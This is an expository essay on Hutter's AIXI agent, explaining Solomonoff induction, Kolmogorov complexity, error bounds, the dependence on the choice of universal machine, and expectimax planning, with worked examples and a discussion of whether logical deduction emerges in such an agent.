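# AIXI and universal induction: the Solomonoff prior, sequential decisions and the absence of built-in deduction

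## Deduction, induction and the question about AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, one that acts on its surroundings, observes the results, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict data from an unknown source with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. No computer can carry out the resulting calculation exactly, but AIXI still serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

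AIXI's definition includes no theorem prover, no axioms about the world and no rules of inference. Hutter thinks an ideal agent can do without them, and that logical reasoning may appear in AIXI's behaviour anyway if it is useful. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what one means by deduction and on how AIXI forms beliefs.

### Deduction and induction

Deduction is inference in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". For example, from "if the battery is flat, the robot stops" and "the battery is flat", it follows that the robot stops. Modus tollens lets us infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", so if the robot has not stopped, the battery is not flat. Both rules work for any statements A and B. But if the robot carries a spare battery, then "if the battery is flat, the robot stops" is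 false, and valid reasoning from it can lead to a false conclusion. Mathematical proofs consist of steps like these. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one standard version of classical logic needs only a handful of general axioms and modus ponens as its single rule.

Induction is inference from observations to general laws or to future observations, and it can always turn out wrong. Someone who sees a thousand ravens, all of them black, might conclude that all ravens are black, or just that the next one will be. Neither conclusion follows logically from the observations, because a white raven next week would not contradict them. The past success of induction doesn't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is itself an induction, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century.

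The conclusion about the next bird matters more for an agent than the other raven conclusion. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that only beliefs about future observations can improve a decision, because past observations have already happened. They also show that many other learning problems reduce to prediction. To classify a new object, for instance, one lists the objects seen so far, each followed by its class, adds the new object at the end and predicts what comes next.

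### Belief and Bayes' rule

Induction doesn't guarantee its conclusions, so it needs a way to express how strongly the evidence supports them. The theory behind AIXI uses probability for this, interpreted as a degree of belief. Two people who have seen different evidence can therefore hold different probabilities without either making a mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine Fred and Scott drawing balls from the same urn and putting each one back. Fred happens to draw 50 white and 20 black, while Scott draws 30 white and 40 black. Fred will think that white balls outnumber black ones, and Scott will think the opposite.

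Beliefs may differ, but the way they change is not a matter of taste. Bayes' rule fixes it:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the belief in H before the data arrive, and P(H | D) is the posterior, the belief in H afterwards. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if H is true. P(D) is the average of this probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

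One example is a puzzle by the statistician I. J. Good, which Rathmanner and Hutter retell. Someone knows that they live in one of two universes but not which, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. They then draw one bird at random from all the birds in their universe, and it is a black raven.

| | All ravens are black | One raven is white |
|---|---|---|
| Black ravens | 100 | 1,000 |
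| White ravens | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Belief before the draw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of drawing a black raven | about 0.0001 | about 0.001 |
| Belief after the draw | about 0.09 | about 0.91 |

Drawing a black raven lowers the belief that all ravens are black from 50 per cent to about 9, because black ravens are about ten times as common in the universe that also has a white one. Putting the bird back and drawing another black raven lowers the belief to about 1 per cent. A white raven would lower it to zero at once, because that observation has zero probability in the all-black universe.

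Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider or how much belief to give each one at the start; the example assumed both. Solomonoff proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving more weight to shorter programs.

### Programs and what no program can do

A program is a finite list of instructions, which one can always write as a string of zeros and ones. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine for carrying out such instructions. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules that determines what the head writes, where it moves and when it stops. Yet nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that such a machine could not carry out. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other such machine from a description of it. An ordinary computer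 would be universal if its memory could grow without limit.

A program can serve as a hypothesis. For example, a program that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever represents the hypothesis that the data alternate. One that takes an agent's actions as input and prints what the agent would then see represents a hypothesis about the agent's whole surroundings. Rathmanner and Hutter think that programs cover essentially every scientific model, because such models consist of precise rules. They add that for quantum mechanics the machine needs a source of random symbols.

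The drawback of so broad a class is that some of its programs run forever, and there is no general way to identify them. Determining whether a program will stop is called the halting problem, and no program solves it in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program that takes the text of any program, works out whether that program would stop when fed its own text, and then runs forever if it would stop and stops if it wouldn't. When fed its own text, the contrary program would have to run forever if it stops and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so no program can solve the halting problem. In practice, a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print something on the next step or never, and there is no general way to find out in advance.

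A weaker kind of answer is still possible. One can guess that the program never stops, run it, and change the guess if it does stop. The guess always ends up right, but while it is still "never", nobody can tell whether it is final. Mathematicians call something limit-computable if a program can produce successive answers that eventually settle on the right one, even if nothing shows when they have settled.

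### Actions, observations and rewards

Turning prediction into behaviour requires an agent and an environment, which is whatever receives the agent's actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the two as a pair of machines that take turns. In each cycle the agent writes an action, and the environment reads it and writes back an observation and a reward. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. The reward is a number, which in chess could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. An agent that loses after forty moves must then work out which of them caused the loss. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent learns about the environment only from what the environment writes.

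The history is the full record of past actions, observations and rewards, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Both matter because Hutter lets the environment's next response depend on everything that has happened so far, not just on the latest action. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of a fixed number of cycles. If it knew the environment, it could calculate the best policy, however long that took. AIXI is for the case where the environment is unknown. It considers every program that could be the environment, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those inconsistent with the history, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter concedes that no program can compute this action outright, and that the best available is a series of answers that converges on it extremely slowly.

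AIXI receives symbols and numbers, and its beliefs are about which symbols and numbers will come next. Its definition contains no statements such as "all ravens are black", though a program it considers might happen to produce only black ravens.

### Logic and probability in early AI

An agent built this way would have looked odd to many early researchers in artificial intelligence. Much of their work went into programs that derived conclusions from explicit rules, such as medical systems that inferred a disease from its symptoms or chess programs that worked out good moves. This approach worked for well-defined problems, but everyday knowledge was harder to handle. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example "the car starts when you turn the key". In classical logic, this implies that the car starts when you turn the key even if the tank is empty, because an extra premise never cancels a conclusion.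 People who say such things mean that the car normally starts, and "normally" proved very awkward to express in axioms.

Solomonoff had argued for starting from induction since the field began. He took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of the field, and circulated a report there called "An Inductive Inference Machine". His full theory followed in 1964. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes what happened next as a wrong turn. In his account, the field settled on deductive logic, could not get its foundations right within it, and then retreated to practical but limited algorithms. Solomonoff and later Peter Cheeseman, who favoured probability and induction, lost out to dominant figures such as Marvin Minsky and Nils Nilsson.

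Hutter acknowledges that this account is one-sided, calling his own paragraph a "caricature" of the history. A few lines later he allows that the failed approaches may only have lacked computing power. So the account is better evidence of what he wanted from a new foundation than of why the old one disappointed. He wanted to start from learning and add logic at a higher level, if he included it at all.

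### What Hutter says about logic

The earlier of Hutter's two main remarks on the subject is a single sentence towards the end of the 2003 article, where he discusses how various AI methods relate to AIXI. Probability theory and utility theory are AIXI's core, and learning from reward is built in. Learning from a teacher's examples is emergent, meaning that it is not part of the definition but arises from what the definition makes the agent do. Hutter gives a worked argument for this claim. He gives no argument for his remark on logic, which is that Boolean reasoning about the external world (reasoning with statements that are simply true or false) "plays, at best, an emergent role".

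The words "at best" allow for logic playing no role at all. The sentence is also about the external world, so it does not settle how an agent like AIXI would treat mathematics, whose statements are not about anything it could observe.

The 2012 paper has more. In a list of the traits that make up intelligence, Hutter calls reasoning arguably the most prominent one in humans, and then remarks that deductive reasoning and logic are not part of AIXI's architecture. The short passage that follows contains three claims, which are easy to run together:

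1. All inference is tentative. There is no sure knowledge of the world, so every conclusion about it is inductive and provisional.
2. Logic and deduction are an "idealized limit". They apply where uncertainties are extremely small, with probabilities extremely close to 1 or 0.
3. Logic might be emergent. AIXI would learn to reason logically if, or because, doing so helps it to collect reward.

Hutter is more confident about some of these claims than others. He presents the claims that inference is tentative and that logic is a limit together as the theory's fundamental assumption. He says it would be very interesting to show that logic emerges, so he had not shown it in 2012. But elsewhere in the same paper he writes without qualification that logic and deduction "are emergent". The cautious wording is probably the better guide to his position, since he introduces the list of traits by admitting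 that most of his claims about them are still unproven.

Hutter uses the absence of built-in deduction to answer a well-known argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Lucas and Penrose conclude from this incompleteness theorem that the human mind is not a computer. Hutter thinks they are wrong to treat minds and machines as infallible deductive machines, since an agent can instead hold all its conclusions provisionally.

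The three claims also need different kinds of support. One can check whether AIXI's inferences are tentative by working out from its definition how it responds to new evidence. The claim that deduction is a limiting case of probabilistic inference is about logic and probability, and does not depend on AIXI. The claim that deductive reasoning will emerge is a prediction about behaviour, so it depends on the environment and what the environment rewards. One could accept that every belief is open to revision and that modus ponens is the limit of probabilistic inference as doubt becomes negligible, and still have no reason to expect that an agent rewarded for winning at chess would come to reason by modus ponens.

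## The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior combines two old principles that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, while William of Ockham, as Rathmanner and Hutter read him, advised keeping only the simplest. Keeping every explanation requires deciding how much to believe each one. The explanations here are programs, and infinitely many programs can't all have the same positive probability without the total becoming infinite. If we kept only the simplest explanation, we would have nothing to fall back on when it turned out to be wrong. The prior avoids both problems by giving each program a weight that shrinks with the program's length but never reaches zero.

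### From programs to weights

Kolmogorov complexity, K, measures an object's simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine U. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A thousand digits picked at random almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is the probability that ℓ fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, spell out the program. For a three-bit program, this probability is one in eight.

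These weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1, which is true as long as no program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by matching each program to a stretch of the numbers between 0 and 1, written in binary. The program 10, for example, corresponds to the numbers that begin 0.10, which fill a stretch of length 1/4. Two stretches overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, and stretches that don't overlap can't have a total length greater than 1, the length of the whole interval. For the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

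### Three programs and four ones

Suppose that there were only three programs, with these made-up lengths:

| Program | Output | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 11111111… | 3 | 1/8 |
| Alternate 1 and 0 | 10101010… | 4 | 1/16 |
| Four ones, then zeros | 11110000… | 7 | 1/128 |

The data so far are 1111. The alternating program is ruled out because it printed a 0 in second place. The other two both fit the data, so only their weights, 1/8 and 1/128, distinguish them. The ratio is 16 to 1, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 16/17, about 94 per cent.

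Counting coin flips gives the same odds. There are 1,024 equally likely series of ten flips. Of these, 128 begin with the three-bit program and 8 begin with the seven-bit program, because a shorter program leaves more of the flips free to fall either way. The simpler hypothesis is therefore sixteen times as probable. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a justification of Ockham's razor, since a rule that treats all inputs alike favours simple outputs.

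If the fifth symbol is a 0, "four ones, then zeros" is the only program left, and the prediction for the sixth symbol is 0 with certainty. The full prior never becomes certain, because infinitely many programs fit any finite data.

### The sum over programs and the mixture over hypotheses

For a finite string x, the full prior is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

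"Minimal" means that p ends at the last bit U has read when it prints the end of x, so the sum doesn't count the same program again with useless bits added. M(x) is the probability that U, fed random bits, prints output beginning with x. The predicted probability that 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. In the example, M(1111) is 17/128 and M(11111) is 16/128, so the predicted probability is again 16/17.

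All the learning in this scheme comes from the universality of the machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a machine that copies its input to its output. Random bits can make it print any string, but a string of n zeros has probability 2^(−n), so even after a thousand zeros this machine's prior gives the next zero a probability of one half. A universal machine can also run a short program that prints zeros forever, and that program soon dominates the prediction.

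The other form of the prior is a weighted average over hypotheses, the universal mixture:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν in the class.

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. Hypotheses in this form may involve chance, such as "these are tosses of a fair coin". The programs in the sum for M are deterministic, but the two forms agree to within a constant factor because a program can read further input bits and use them as its source of chance. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call such programs samplers. The simplest sampler copies the remaining input to the output. If its code is ten bits long, it contributes 2^(−10) × 2^(−n) to M(x) for every string x of n symbols, which is the fair-coin probability of x with a weight of 2^(−10).

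Unlike the probabilities in an ordinary distribution, those M gives for the next symbol can sum to less than one, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Suppose the example had a fourth program, five bits long, that prints 1111 and then prints nothing more. Its weight is 4/128, so M(1111) rises to 21/128. The next symbol is now 1 with probability 16/21 and 0 with probability 1/21, and the remaining 4/21 is assigned to neither symbol. Such a function is called a semimeasure.

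Removing the silent programs would require solving the halting problem. For the same reason, no program can list exactly those hypotheses whose probabilities always add up to one. Solomonoff's theory, in the rigorous form that Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, therefore admits semimeasures as hypotheses too. One can then approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding a program's weight whenever its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x) without exceeding it, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. One can rescale M so that the probabilities add up to one, but the rescaled version is harder to approximate.

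### Dominance and the bound on errors

The guarantees about M rest on one simple property, dominance. For every hypothesis ν in the class and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

The inequality holds because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the right-hand side is one of them. The mixture therefore gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the best hypothesis gives them. This fraction may be very small, but it doesn't shrink as the data accumulate.

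For a deterministic sequence, a short derivation from this bounds the total error. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence x₁x₂x₃….

1. M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−K), because the sum that defines M includes that program's contribution.
2. M(x₁…xₙ) = M(x₁) × M(x₂ | x₁) × … × M(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁), by the definition of conditional probability.
3. Taking the negative natural logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the total of −ln M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) over the n steps is at most K ln 2.
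4. Any probability p satisfies 1 − p ≤ −ln p. The total of 1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is therefore also at most K ln 2.
5. K ln 2 doesn't depend on n, so the limit holds for the whole infinite sequence.

1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) is the probability that M gives to everything except the correct next symbol. If the shortest program that outputs the sequence is 100 bits long, these probabilities add up to at most 69.3 over all time, so M can give more than half its probability to something wrong at most 138 times, however long the sequence runs. Because the total is finite, the probabilities must also shrink towards zero.

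In the three-program example, the weights are 16/25, 8/25 and 1/25 when scaled up to sum to one. By the argument above, the total error is at most the negative logarithm of the true program's weight.

| Program that generates the data | Scaled weight | Total probability given to wrong symbols | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 16/25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Alternate 1 and 0 | 8/25 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
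| Four ones, then zeros | 1/25 | 1.26 | 3.22 |

The third step is a useful result by itself. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) defines a predictor's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so low probabilities lead to large losses. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a constant, on every sequence. This requires no assumption about where the data come from. But Sterkenburg also points out that on some sequences, a predictor in the class eventually gets everything right while the mixture does not, so a stronger and perhaps more natural guarantee to hope for does not hold.

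### Random sources

Most data involve chance, or seem to. A perfect predictor of fair coin tosses can only say "one half" each time, so the fair test of M is how close its probabilities come to the true ones. Let μ be the distribution that generates the data. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and μ's probability for every possible next symbol, square the differences and add them up. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total over all steps is finite:

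total expected squared difference < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

M's predictions therefore converge to μ's with probability one, whatever computable μ happens to be.

The theorem limits the total error but does not specify when it occurs. In the example, if "four ones, then zeros" is the true program, by far the largest error comes at the fifth symbol, after several correct predictions have raised confidence in "all ones". A program that prints ones for a million steps and then the digits of π is only slightly longer than one that makes the same change after ten steps. The limit on total error is therefore nearly the same for both, and the theorem cannot be used to predict the change in either case. No one can calculate how much of the permitted error remains, because that requires knowing K(μ), which no program can compute in general.

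Rathmanner and Hutter present a more informative limit on future errors: after n observations, the expected error still to come is at most (K(μ | x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ when the data x are available as an extra input. They imagine a source that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The original limit therefore allows a total error of around 700,000. Once the picture has appeared, a very short program ("copy it again") describes everything that follows, and the limit on future errors becomes tiny. The limit shrinks because the future resembles the past. If the source is about to produce something complicated and new, K(μ | x) and the limit are still large.

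After a sequence of n ones, M gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), to within a constant factor. This is because for every n there is a program that prints n ones and then zeros, and its length is mostly the length of a description of n. Round numbers have shorter descriptions, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may look absurd, but note that both probabilities are negligible. The probability of a 0 never reaches zero, which bears on whether M can assign probability 1 to a universal law.

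The bound for random sources doesn't directly cover even a coin with an unknown bias if that bias is a number no program can compute, because then no program computes μ and K(μ) is undefined. Statisticians deal with an unknown bias by averaging over all its possible values. Rathmanner and Hutter show that M does almost as well as any such average that a program can compute, with an extra loss proportional to the length of that program.

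Troiani and Murfet worked out in September 2026 how this happens inside the sum over programs. For a given statistical model, they construct a single sampler. It uses random bits to pick a rough region of possible parameter values and generates a data point from the centre of that region. It then repeatedly narrows the region and generates another data point. The regions shrink fast enough that the error at step t, measured on a logarithmic scale, is at most 1/t², so the total error never exceeds π²/6. The probability that the sampler gives to any data therefore stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact average over all parameter values. Because the sampler is one of the programs that M includes, dominance ensures that M gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the sampler gives it.

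Known formulas from statistics can be used with this result. For well-behaved models, not knowing the parameters adds about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, where n is the number of data points. Learning the bias of a coin from 1,000 tosses therefore takes about five more bits than someone who knew the best value would need. In other models, including neural networks, many parameter settings give the same predictions, and a quantity called the learning coefficient replaces half the number of parameters as the multiplier of log₂ n. The result is an upper limit on the extra bits, so M may need fewer. The limit also has an additive constant, which includes the length of a program for the whole model and may well be the largest term when there is little data.

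### The choice of universal machine

Every number so far depends on U. The invariance theorem is the usual reason for not worrying about this. If U and V are both universal, V can run any program for U using an interpreter of some fixed length c. An object's complexity on V is therefore at most c bits more than its complexity on U, and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. *Realism about the external world* reports that researchers generally treat the choice of machine as unimportant for this reason, and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

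A small change to the example shows how much predictions can still depend on the choice of machine. A new machine V, built from U, prints four ones and then zeros if its first input bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input on U. "Four ones, then zeros" now takes one bit, while "all ones" takes four. After 1111, the odds that a zero comes next are slightly better than 8 to 1, and the probability of another 1 has fallen from 94 per cent to 11. V is still universal, because it can run every program for U with one extra bit. Its limit on total error is therefore at most ln 2, or about 0.7, higher for any sequence, so the two machines are almost equally good by the standard of the theorems.

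One more observation would settle this disagreement, but someone could then build a machine that favours five ones followed by zeros, or six. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any finite data and any continuation, there is a universal machine whose prior favours that continuation. The convergence theorems take one machine and let the data grow, so they don't give an amount of data after which all machines agree. Young cites a result by Jan Leike and Hutter that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the limits on error arbitrarily large. The damage can be worse for an agent than for a predictor, since a bad prior may keep the agent from ever taking the actions that would correct the prior.

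Rathmanner and Hutter call rigged machines a "philosophical nuisance". In their view, a machine that gives a long, complicated string a one-bit program is unnatural, because whoever built it would have had to know the string already. They propose to count a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They concede that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. The test also admits V, because an interpreter for V on U needs only one short special case. It does exclude machines with a large amount of specific information hidden inside.

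Their other remedy is to put everything already known, perhaps all of science, before the new data. The combined string is then very long, and they expect the choice of machine to make little difference to what M predicts next. This is persuasive against accidental bias but isn't a complete answer, because one can still build a machine with a very short code for "carry on as before until symbol n, then print zeros". Such a machine needs only the number n built in, however complicated the background knowledge is.

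*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers a newer version of the defence. It separates a shared minimal universal machine from each person's background knowledge, which the machine uses as an extra source of information. People can still use any programming language, because its interpreter counts as part of their background knowledge. The choice of minimal machine then matters little, provided that people agree on one, and the error bounds explicitly include the influence of background knowledge. This seems a better way to account for that influence, but it doesn't show that two people with different backgrounds should make the same prediction.

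*Realism about the external world* (2026) is more modest, and counts as predictions of its theory only those that are the same for every universal machine. This avoids the charge of arbitrariness, but hardly any prediction about the next symbol qualifies, because some machine will favour any given continuation of any finite data. The predictions that do qualify are mostly about the long run, for example that the probability of another 1 approaches certainty after more and more ones.

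Young proves that averaging over all universal machines, with any choice of weights, gives an ordinary Solomonoff prior for some universal machine. Averaging therefore only replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights.

### Whether the prior is objective

Rathmanner and Hutter describe the universal prior as "completely objective". The most careful attempt to support something like this starts from principles of rational behaviour instead of from programs. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, set an agent the task of choosing a program as its guess about the source of a sequence, and place four demands on its choices:

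- Computability: the agent must deliver its guess as a program for the reference machine.
- Rationality: its choices must be consistent across different rewards. If it would accept each of two bets, for instance, it must also accept both together.
- Indifference: before any data arrive, its choice may depend only on the lengths of the programs and on the rewards.
- Time consistency: it may not change its guess when an observation agrees with that guess and the rewards stay the same.

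By a theorem about bets, an agent that meets the rationality demand must act as if it had probabilities for the possible programs. A flat boundary divides the bets it accepts from those it rejects, and the slope of the boundary gives the probabilities. Indifference then fixes their starting values, and time consistency leads to updating by conditional probability. Together, the four demands give Solomonoff induction.

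The derivation is valuable because it shows that an agent needs no explicit probabilities inside it to count as a Solomonoff predictor. It still depends on the choice of universal machine, as Sunehag and Hutter make clear with the example of a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Someone who first asks "fruit or vegetable?" and then "which fruit?", and is indifferent each time, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Someone who is indifferent among all three from the start gives each 1/3. The probabilities differ because the two people describe the possibilities differently, and for programs the universal machine determines the description.

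Sterkenburg places the dispute within a wider disagreement about induction. On the standard Bayesian view, a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely and that suit some circumstances but not others. Solomonoff's theory seems to avoid this problem by assuming only that the source is computable. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to assess. He then considers the weaker claim that, even if the world isn't computable, every prediction method people could actually use is, and M does as well as any of them. That would make M the best attainable method without assuming anything about nature.

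But M is then not one of the methods people could use. Sterkenburg traces this to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a logic of induction. Given any computable predictor, a program can generate an endless sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's use of semimeasures does not avoid the problem. Although M can be approximated from below, a more general version of Putnam's argument still applies.

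Defenders of the Solomonoff prior answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by noting that all Solomonoff priors converge on data from a computable source. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that it can be approximated. These replies conflict, because any computable approximation that is a proper probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's construction. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they converge. A theorem about Bayesian updating implies that at least one of them must then give a positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. Defenders could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences, but this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the theory was meant to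 avoid.

One possible reply is to hold M itself as the standard and use approximations only to estimate what it recommends, as a chemist uses approximate methods in place of quantum electrodynamics. Rathmanner and Hutter defend M as a "gold standard" in this way, and compare it to the perfect strategy for chess, which is well defined although no machine can search every possible game. On this view, disagreement between two approximations shows only that at least one of them is a poor estimate. But a person or a physical machine may not be able to have an uncomputable prior, because everything it does follows from some computable procedure. If it can't, the approximation is the only prior it has, and any blind spots in the approximation are also blind spots in its own reasoning.

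The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to M as a guide for real reasoners than to M as a definition. AIXI uses the exact prior, so the convergence theorems still apply. But AIXI is not fully defined until someone chooses a universal machine, and that choice can determine what AIXI predicts until it has received a good deal of data.

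## How AIXI chooses its actions

Universal induction gives an agent probabilities for what it will observe, but no rule for choosing actions. The best action may lower the agent's reward now and raise it much later, so the agent also has to plan. Planning is easiest to understand when the agent already knows its environment.

### Acting in a known environment

Suppose the agent knows μ, the true probability of every observation and reward after any history and action. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of the rewards the agent will collect by following it within its horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks. In the simplest case, the horizon is the end of a fixed lifetime of m cycles.

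The agent can find the best policy by working backwards. For every history that could precede the last cycle, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, and that reward is the history's value. One cycle earlier, it picks the action with the highest expected sum of the immediate reward and the value of the history that results. It carries on like this until it reaches the present. For a history h, an action a, an observation o and a reward r, the rule is

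V(h) = max over a of the sum over all o and r of μ(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(haor)],

where haor is h extended by one cycle, and V is zero once the lifetime is over. This is expectimax, planning that alternates between averaging over what the agent may observe and maximizing over what it may do.

The alternation matters because it lets expectimax pick the best second action separately for each possible observation, and so give looking its full value. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups, and the agent may look under one cup before choosing. A plan that fixes both actions in advance finds the coin half the time, while a plan that chooses after looking always finds it.

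The rule is a form of the Bellman equation, the standard tool of sequential decision theory. Hutter's version treats the complete history as the state, whereas textbook versions usually use states that can recur, such as positions in chess. A complete history never recurs, so the agent can't learn by returning to the same state and trying a different action.

The horizon strongly affects behaviour. Hutter notes that a chess agent that maximizes only its next reward would play very badly, even if it earned rewards for capturing pieces. An unlimited horizon also causes problems. He imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, and earns reward only on holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. With an unlimited lifetime, working longer always increases the ratio of holiday to work, so the agent can put off the holiday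 forever and earn nothing.

A common remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less and less weight so that their total stays finite. The effective horizon is the number of cycles that carry nearly all the weight. Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI, but his later work on universal machines makes that claim hard to maintain.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI is the agent that results from replacing μ with the universal mixture ξ. The programs in the mixture now read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. In cycle k, Hutter's one-line version of AIXI takes the action

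aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−length(q)),

where the last sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^(−length(q)) is the weight of program q, a possible environment.
- Σ(q) adds up the weights of the programs that respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Everything before cycle k is the real history, so a program that would have printed anything else contributes nothing. Everything from cycle k onwards is one possible future.
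- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in that future. Past rewards don't appear, because no action can change them.
- Σ(oₘrₘ) combines the possible observations and rewards of the last cycle, each weighted by the programs that predict it.
- max(aₘ) picks the best last action for each history that might lead up to it.
- The dots stand for the same pair, a maximum and a sum, in every cycle between the present and the last.
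- arg max(aₖ) returns the action that achieves the highest total, not the total itself.

Each program must print its response to an action before it reads the next one, so no environment can respond to actions AIXI hasn't taken yet. The weights don't add up to one, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best. After AIXI acts and the environment responds, k increases by one and AIXI repeats the calculation with the longer history.

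Defining a specific agent still requires choosing the possible actions, observations and rewards, the lifetime m and the universal machine U. The formula then determines every action, except when actions tie for best.

### Left or right

Suppose that an agent can choose "left" or "right" in each cycle, and that only two programs, hypotheses A and B, fit what it knows. A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for left and 0 for right. B is 4 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for left and 1 for right. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to one.

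Trying right once reveals which hypothesis is true. The agent should then stay with right if the reward is 1 and go back to left if it is 0.

| Plan for m cycles | Total if A is true | Total if B is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5m | 0.5m | 0.5m |
| Right first, then whichever pays more | 0.5(m − 1) | m | 0.6m − 0.4 |

With m cycles left, the expected total is 0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 × m = 0.6m − 0.4 for trying right and 0.5m for staying left. Trying right is therefore better only when m is greater than 4. The expected totals for trying right and staying left are 0.8 and 1 with two cycles left, and 5.6 and 5 with ten left.

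An agent that maximized only its next reward would never try right, since its expected immediate reward is 0.2 for right and 0.5 for left. AIXI tries right when enough cycles remain for the expected gain in later rewards to exceed the immediate loss. Exploring has value only because later actions can depend on what the agent learns; the formula has no separate bonus for curiosity.

In general, exploring is worthwhile when m is greater than (1 − w)/w, where w is B's scaled weight. This threshold equals the odds against B, which here are 4 to 1. If B were 12 bits long instead of 4, the odds would be 1,024 to 1, and trying right would be worthwhile only if AIXI had more than 1,024 cycles. Each extra bit in B doubles the lifetime required, so the choice of universal machine, which determines B's length, affects what AIXI does as well as what it predicts.

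If the lifetime is too short, AIXI chooses left every time. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for left, so its observations never change their weights. All its predictions are correct, but if B is true it collects only half the available reward.

### What the definition contains

AIXI's definition combines learning by weighting programs, planning by expectimax, and a reward that determines which futures it prefers. It also includes memory, because the calculation uses the entire history.

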